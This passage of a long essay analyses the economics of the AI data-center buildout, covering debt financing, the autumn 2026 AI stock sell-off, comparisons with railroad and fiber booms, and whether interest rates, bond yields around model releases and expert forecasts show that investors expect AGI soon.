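Borrowing changes who bears the loss, which could be a pension fund instead of Amazon's shareholders, but it does not in itself waste capital. It can lead to waste when lenders underestimate the risk and lend too cheaply, because companies then build data centers they would not have built with their own money. In January the Bank for International Settlements, in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), considered the risks to the wider economy moderate but noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. The Bank of England was more worried by November, though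 it found that trouble in one market had so far done little damage in others.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On November 5, two days after the American midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to nearly 12 percent below its October 6 record. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025, as KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported. Nvidia fell 9 percent and its rival AMD fell 17 percent. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion of market value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

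Most analysts attributed the sell-off in AI stocks to politics. Democrats had won a sweeping victory, and voters had backed limits on data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the US capacity planned for 2028 at risk. Investors also worried about whether AI spending would earn a return, and about smaller cloud companies that had found it harder to borrow since interest rates rose in late summer.

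Fear of construction limits is poor evidence that the world has too many chips. If nobody can build new data centers, the ones already running become scarcer and their rents should rise. Nvidia's shares would still fall, because its customers would have nowhere to put new chips. But construction limits could themselves waste capital by leaving companies with racks they have paid for and can't switch on.

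The financing worries are more telling. The price of insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default for five years rose to a record of about $1.27 million a year. If lenders got back 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that price would correspond to roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year, though part of the price rewards the insurer for taking the risk. CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value in a month. If the company failed, its data centers would probably keep running under new owners, but the next company like it would struggle to raise money.

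Share prices partly recovered later in November after another steep fall. A lasting crash would hurt people who have never bought an AI share, because Americans now hold a record 37.9 percent of their household wealth in corporate equities. Zitron calculates that nine companies tied to AI make up about 29 percent of the S&P 500. Furman estimates that the share boom has added as much to GDP as the buildout itself, since people who feel richer spend more. In his simulation, if the share boom and the buildout both reversed, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after, well short of a recession. He warns that this result comes from a single model.

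### Railways, fiber and chips

Optimists often say that even a bubble leaves something useful behind. Many American railroad companies went bankrupt in the nineteenth century, but trains kept running on their tracks. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more optical fiber than anybody needed. Several collapsed, and other companies later used the cables to carry broadband and video.

The AI buildout is larger than the telecom boom. The Wachters put that boom's peak at about 1.5 percent of GDP, compared with 2.4 percent for the five biggest AI investors in 2026. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that AI infrastructure will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. At an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year, that would exceed the booms in railroads, highways and telecommunications.

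Building too early is wasteful even when the asset lasts. If a company lays a $100 cable ten years before anybody needs it, and the money could have earned 8 percent a year elsewhere, building early costs society about $54. A $100 chip that sits unused for ten years wastes the full $100, because by then nobody will want it.

Not all the money is spent on chips, however. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, stresses how much of the boom is physical infrastructure, including buildings, cooling and power equipment. If a quarter of the $800 billion is spent on assets that last 20 years, the revenue needed for a year's purchases falls from $200 billion to about $170 billion. After a crash, a new owner could also fill the same buildings with newer chips.

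The H100 glut of 2024 also turned out better than the comparison with fiber suggests. Startups lost money on the hours they had reserved, but other people used those chips cheaply, and by 2026 demand had caught up while the chips were still working. A glut wastes only part of a chip's life if it lasts a year or two, but nearly all of it if it lasts five.

### Which criticisms survive if AGI comes soon

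The objection about revenue is much weaker if AGI arrives while the chips are still useful. AI that could do nearly all intellectual work would need to earn only 2.5 percent of the world's wages to pay for $800 billion of chips every year. Small productivity gains in 2026 would be an equally weak objection, since they come from systems that AGI would replace.

Competition between labs would also waste less capital than it now seems to. If one lab builds AGI and the others fail, it can rent their chips, as Anthropic already does with Colossus 1. The losing labs' training runs and research would be harder to reuse, but most of the money goes to hardware.

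The criticism of how companies finance the buildout still holds. Lenders have to be repaid on schedule, and a financial crisis in 2027 would do damage even if AGI arrived in 2029. Creditors could take over existing data centers, but the data centers that went unbuilt because of the crisis would leave compute in short supply just when it was most valuable. Somebody who expects AGI soon therefore has a particular reason to worry about fragile debt.

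Chips that sit in warehouses without power also remain a waste if the same money could have sped up the power connections.

AGI could even make it more costly to have displaced other investment. It would make thinking cheap, but somebody would still have to manufacture the drugs and machines it designed. In Restrepo's model, chips lose value when other kinds of work hold back growth. If AGI arrives before capable robots, the factories that companies decided not to build in 2026 might have been worth more than some of the data centers they built instead.

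## Whether investors expect AGI soon, and whether they should

Someone who buys compute ahead of AGI gets a bargain only if sellers and lenders don't expect AGI themselves. Judging by share prices, they seem to expect it. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion while it was losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

But, as the Wachters' calculation suggests, AI companies could earn enough to justify high share prices without AGI. Someone who thinks AI will only be a very good business tool can still want to own Nvidia shares.

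Belief in AGI might not even raise share prices. If investors expected AI to wipe out humanity, they would pay less for shares. If they expected it to make everyone rich, they would want a higher return before putting money aside, and that also lowers what they will pay today. For a company whose dividends grow steadily:

share price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)

Nobody can work out from a share price alone what buyers believe about AGI, because AGI could raise both dividend growth and the return investors require. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, its dividends grow 3 percent a year and investors want an 8 percent return, which makes it worth $100. If AGI raised growth to 7 percent and the required return to 12 percent, the share would still be worth $100. If the required return rose to 14 percent instead, the price would drop to $71. A chipmaker's shares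 could do well anyway, because its profits might grow much faster than other companies' profits.

### The interest-rate test

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested looking instead at real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting expected inflation. They focused on transformative AI, meaning AI that causes large and lasting changes to economic growth or humanity's chances of survival. People have little reason to save if they expect to be very rich or dead soon. Either expectation should therefore raise real rates, because less money would be available to borrow.

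The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

- **r** is the real interest rate.
- **ρ** is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it.
- **g** is the growth rate of consumption.
- **γ** is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. It is the same quantity as η in GATE.

Suppose ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1. With growth of 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent, because someone who will be 30 percent richer next year values a dollar received then at only 77 cents today. To make up for that difference and the 1 percent discount, they would need to get back about $1.31 for each dollar they lend.

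The risk of extinction raises interest rates through ρ. If humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying out within a year, a lender has only a 50 percent chance of being around to collect. To break even on a $10 loan, the lender has to ask for $20 back, an interest rate of 100 percent.

Chow and colleagues put different timelines into a model where the economy grows 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives. In the model, there is then an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent and a 15 percent chance that humanity dies out.

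| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45 percent by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13 points |

Whether AI turns out well makes little difference to the rate in the model. With the timeline in the third row, the rate is 5.8 percent if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3 percent if it is certain to kill everyone.

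The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and no rate in their data had ever been above 5 percent. They concluded that investors gave very little probability to transformative AI within ten years.

Some evidence supports both parts of the formula. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a later paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), found that higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Their original essay also cites research on Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, so they do invest less in their future when they expect a shorter life. But no country in the growth data grew anywhere near 30 percent a year, so the test relies on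 the formula still working far outside past experience.

The formula also leaves out uncertainty. If people are unsure how fast the economy will grow, they save more in case it does badly. The paper's version of the rule, written with the same symbols, is:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v

Here *v* is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is. Suppose γ is 1, and AI raises expected growth from 2 to 4 percent but also raises the standard deviation of growth from zero to 20 percentage points. The two effects cancel out, and the interest rate stays at 3 percent.

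New products could weaken the link too. If AI leads to treatments that add decades to people's lives, even someone much richer may badly want more money to pay for them. People who expect such treatments have a good reason to keep saving.

### Whether anyone could profit from the bet

The test assumes that well-informed investors would correct interest rates that were too low, because they could make a fortune by betting against bonds before rates rose. Existing bonds lose value when rates rise, and Chow and colleagues estimated that a rise of 3 percentage points in long-term rates would take about $1 trillion off the value of US government bonds.

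Critics reply that the money might arrive too late to be useful. Suppose an investor stakes $100 on rates rising and wins $1,000. If rates jump three years before AGI, the investor has three years to spend the winnings. If they jump only when AGI arrives, the investor may be dead, or ten times richer. With γ at 1, someone ten times richer values a dollar a tenth as much, so the $1,000 is worth no more to them than the $100 was when they staked it.

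An investor who sees this would skip the bet and spend more now. But even a billionaire can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. Interest rates would move only if millions of ordinary savers changed their plans, so rates may reflect what those savers believe more than what the best-informed investors know.

This is a serious objection, but it applies only if other investors fail to notice AGI coming until it is too late. Chow and colleagues point out that an investor can also gain without waiting for others to change their minds, by borrowing at today's low rates and spending the money. The world after AGI may also be less extreme than the objection assumes. If property rights survive and there are still things worth buying, the investor's winnings would still have some value.

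A company that stockpiles compute for profit can't argue that money won't matter after AGI, because then it would have no reason to own a chip that earns $28.50 an hour. A lab might want the chips for another reason, such as having more influence over how AGI turns out, but then it needs to justify the purchase on those grounds.

### What bond yields do when a new model comes out

Another approach is to look at how bond yields change when there is news about AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at the current price. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, first posted in 2025 and revised in July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

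Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds, which measure real interest rates, also fell. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi think information may have leaked early, since labs let some outside experts try new models in advance.

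To check whether this was a coincidence, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. When they counted 15 trading days on either side of each release and allowed for the number of bonds they tested, a result this extreme would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13 percent, too high to rule out luck.

They then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using the median prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus of when the first general AI system will appear. That prediction moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 "good news" releases, and the fall was statistically significant only there. It remained significant when measured over 30 days on either side of each release, but not in a stricter test that shifts the whole series of yields backward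 and forward in time.

Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, by contrast, mostly behaved no differently around releases than at other times. The bond result is therefore some evidence that investors think AI could affect the whole economy.

The fall in yields is puzzling because the Ramsey rule implies that real rates should rise if good news about AI makes people expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

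The simplest explanation is that investors became more pessimistic about growth, or thought an extreme outcome less likely. In the basic model Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because, in the Ramsey rule with γ at 2, a change in *g* has twice the effect of a change in ρ. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to almost 1.5 percentage points a year. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that pessimistic.

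A lower chance of extinction or limitless wealth can't be the whole explanation either. Either outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless, so a change in its likelihood should affect both prices equally. But ordinary long-term bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones.

Another explanation is inequality. Maresca describes a model of this in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If AI mainly enriches people who own shares, everyone else may worry about their wages and put more money into safe bonds, pushing yields down. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.

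If he is right, low interest rates are poor evidence that AGI is far away. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this problem, arguing that rich investors matter most for asset prices, so their desire to spend more would push rates up even if nobody else gained. Economic theory doesn't settle the question, since a year earlier Maresca (2025) had found the opposite effect in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In Maresca's model, households with more wealth when transformative AI arrives control more AI labor afterward, and the competition for wealth raises interest rates.

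A third possibility is that AI makes government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield on it. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, note that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make existing US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. However, if investors thought the debt had become safer, the price of insuring it against default should have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in that price.

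*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) complicates the puzzle. It examines yields around the releases of 47 models, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open-weight ones, so the effect across all the models was roughly zero. There was also no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

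Of the three explanations, inequality fits this best. A closed model may mostly enrich the company that owns it, while an open-weight model spreads the gains more widely. The government-debt explanation fits badly because an open-weight model that raised productivity should also raise tax revenue. But in some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open-weight releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend, and there have been so few releases that all of these patterns could change with more data.

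### Why real yields rose in 2026

Real interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first proposed their test. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but still within the normal historical range and far below the level he would expect if investors anticipated 30 percent growth.

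By mid-August the rate was around 3 percent, close to an 18-year high, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). British and German 10-year real yields were at about their highest in more than a decade.

The American rate had therefore risen by 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022. If expectations of transformative AI caused the whole rise, it would correspond to roughly a one-in-four chance of transformative AI by 2043 in Chow and colleagues' model. That is substantial but far below what someone with short timelines believes, and AI expectations almost certainly did not cause the whole rise.

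Part of the rise in interest rates may come from AI companies' borrowing. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Buyers wanted higher returns to buy so much new debt. This would raise interest rates even if the buyers gave no thought to AGI, so it is evidence of what the borrowers expect, not what the buyers expect.

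Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the government's budget deficit instead. In early 2026, American companies outside finance were, as a group, still saving more than they invested, whereas during the dot-com boom they had become net borrowers. Robertson puts the government's 2026 deficit at $1.9 trillion. Even if the tech companies kept borrowing at the same pace all year, their bonds would total less than a fifth of that.

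The deficit's size is a good reason to think it keeps yields high. It is less clear that the deficit explains why yields rose in 2026, since governments were already borrowing heavily and AI companies' borrowing had more than doubled. Brooks' data also ends in the first quarter, before much of that borrowing happened.

The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that AI investment is the main cause of higher interest rates. Spending on data centers has soared, but investment in housing has weakened, and total private investment has stayed at about the same share of GDP since 2018. Cristina Arellano, an economist there, adds that underlying interest rates depend mostly on how fast consumption grows. Technology makes up about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption.

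The sell-off in AI shares in November offered a rough test of whether the AI boom had been holding up long-term yields. If it had, they should have dropped when investors lost confidence in the boom. Brooks' *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) reports that two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the ten-year yield that investors expected a decade ahead did not. He concludes that deficits are holding it up.

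That conclusion is too strong. Investors were worried about limits on building data centers, which would mainly reduce borrowing over the next few years, so there was little reason for yields in the 2040s to change. Figures for the whole of November support him somewhat better. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports that inflation-linked bonds around the world lost 1.91 percent that month, while ordinary government bonds lost 0.43 percent. That suggests real yields rose in a month when enthusiasm for AI fell, though falling oil prices and tougher central banks also affected both markets.

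Ordinary economic growth also helped raise interest rates. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* attributes the rise since August to a stronger economy and the borrowing that goes with it, disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve's first rate increase. With so many other causes, expectations of AGI can explain little of the rise.

The test can detect whether investors expect growth of 30 percent a year, but Halperin thinks an expectation of 5 percent would be hard to see in interest rates. Growth of 5 percent would be very fast for a rich country, and AI that caused it could easily make chips very profitable. Investors may therefore have rejected the most extreme version of AGI without rejecting a milder version that would still make buying compute worthwhile.

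### When forecasters expect AGI

Whether investors are right depends on when AGI is likely to arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier labs, expect AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put it in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

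The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, polled a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked when AI would beat 90 percent of professionals in every job that isn't mainly physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047.

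| Forecaster | What AI has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of frontier labs | AGI, with varying definitions | Within one to four years |
| Prediction markets and computing trends | AGI, with varying definitions | 2030s |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Beat 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 |
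| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Fully automate all jobs | 2116 |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The same survey of AI researchers produced forecasts of both 2047 and 2116, because the definition behind the later date also requires businesses to replace their workers. Sarma and colleagues say that even with a single definition, the wording of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

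The panel's milestone is also stricter than a stockpiler needs. If AI could beat 90 percent of programmers, lawyers and accountants but only half of all psychotherapists, it would not have met the milestone, yet customers might already be paying trillions of dollars a year for it. A chip could therefore sell for $250,000 long before 2050, even if AI doesn't meet the panel's standard in every job until then.

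Differing definitions don't fully explain the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

The panel's date also fits poorly with bond prices. A median of 2050 means roughly even odds within 24 years, which is close to the third row of Chow and colleagues' table. If the milestone led to growth of 30 percent a year, real interest rates should be almost 3 percentage points higher than they would be without AI. The actual rise since 2022, from all causes, is half that. So even forecasters whom Silicon Valley would consider very cautious seem to expect more from AI than bond investors do, unless they think the milestone would have a much smaller effect on growth, which is quite possible because it excludes physical work.

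### How fast AI is improving

Forecasts have mostly been moving earlier. The researchers' median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey conducted a year before. The 2047 estimate is now three years old, and even the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before the autumn's advances.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale, is one way to track those advances. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, beating the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate and puts the record ahead of the earlier trend.

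The index is good for comparing models and noticing when progress speeds up. But no score on it corresponds to AGI, so it can't be used to calculate when AGI will arrive. It also consists of tests, which usually come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, whereas much paid work has neither.

There are also signs of faster progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own computer code. The same month, the evaluation organization METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual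 rules for how models improve with more compute would have suggested a slowdown.

OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of further improvements in pretraining as early as 2027. If that happens, AGI could arrive sooner than the older trends imply, and forecasts of long timelines based on those trends would be badly out of date.

METR's finding is probably the best recent evidence for short timelines, but it covers less than a year of faster progress at one company, on one kind of text. A model that predicts code much better may not be much better at running a three-month project or asking for help at the right time. Buyers also can't infer the diffusion lag from a lower loss.

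Faster pretraining does not necessarily make compute more valuable. If it comes from better methods, the effect on chip prices depends on the elasticity of demand, as with other efficiency gains.

### Who gains from which forecast

Lab leaders benefit when investors expect AGI soon, since investors are more likely to put up $110 billion for a company that may be two years from AGI than for one that may be 25 years away. Chipmakers, cloud companies and brokers such as SemiAnalysis also benefit, because customers who believe in short timelines order earlier.

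The lab leaders may still be right. They see models that nobody outside their companies has used, and they have been right to expect fast progress. Amodei's short timeline was also inconvenient for him in February, because it led Patel to ask why Anthropic was not buying more compute.

People who predict a distant date have less money at stake, but their incentives are also imperfect. Unless AGI arrives early, nobody can check a forecast of 2050 for decades, so an expert who gets it wrong may face no consequences until then. Critics of the AI industry can also build an audience by predicting that the boom will fail.

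The interest-rate test is appealing mainly because bond investors lose money when they are wrong. But many plan to sell within months, and over that period a central bank decision or a change in the deficit matters far more than AGI. These investors can do their jobs well without having thought much about AGI.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict. For now, the people with the best information about AI are mostly the ones with the most to gain from short timelines. But forecasters without that interest have also been moving toward shorter timelines, and METR's calculation supports them. This evidence is enough for investors to give AGI within five years a substantial probability, and a higher one than long-term bond prices seem to imply. It doesn't settle whether a company should have its compute ready in 2028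 or 2031, and three years of rent on a data center can cost as much as building it.
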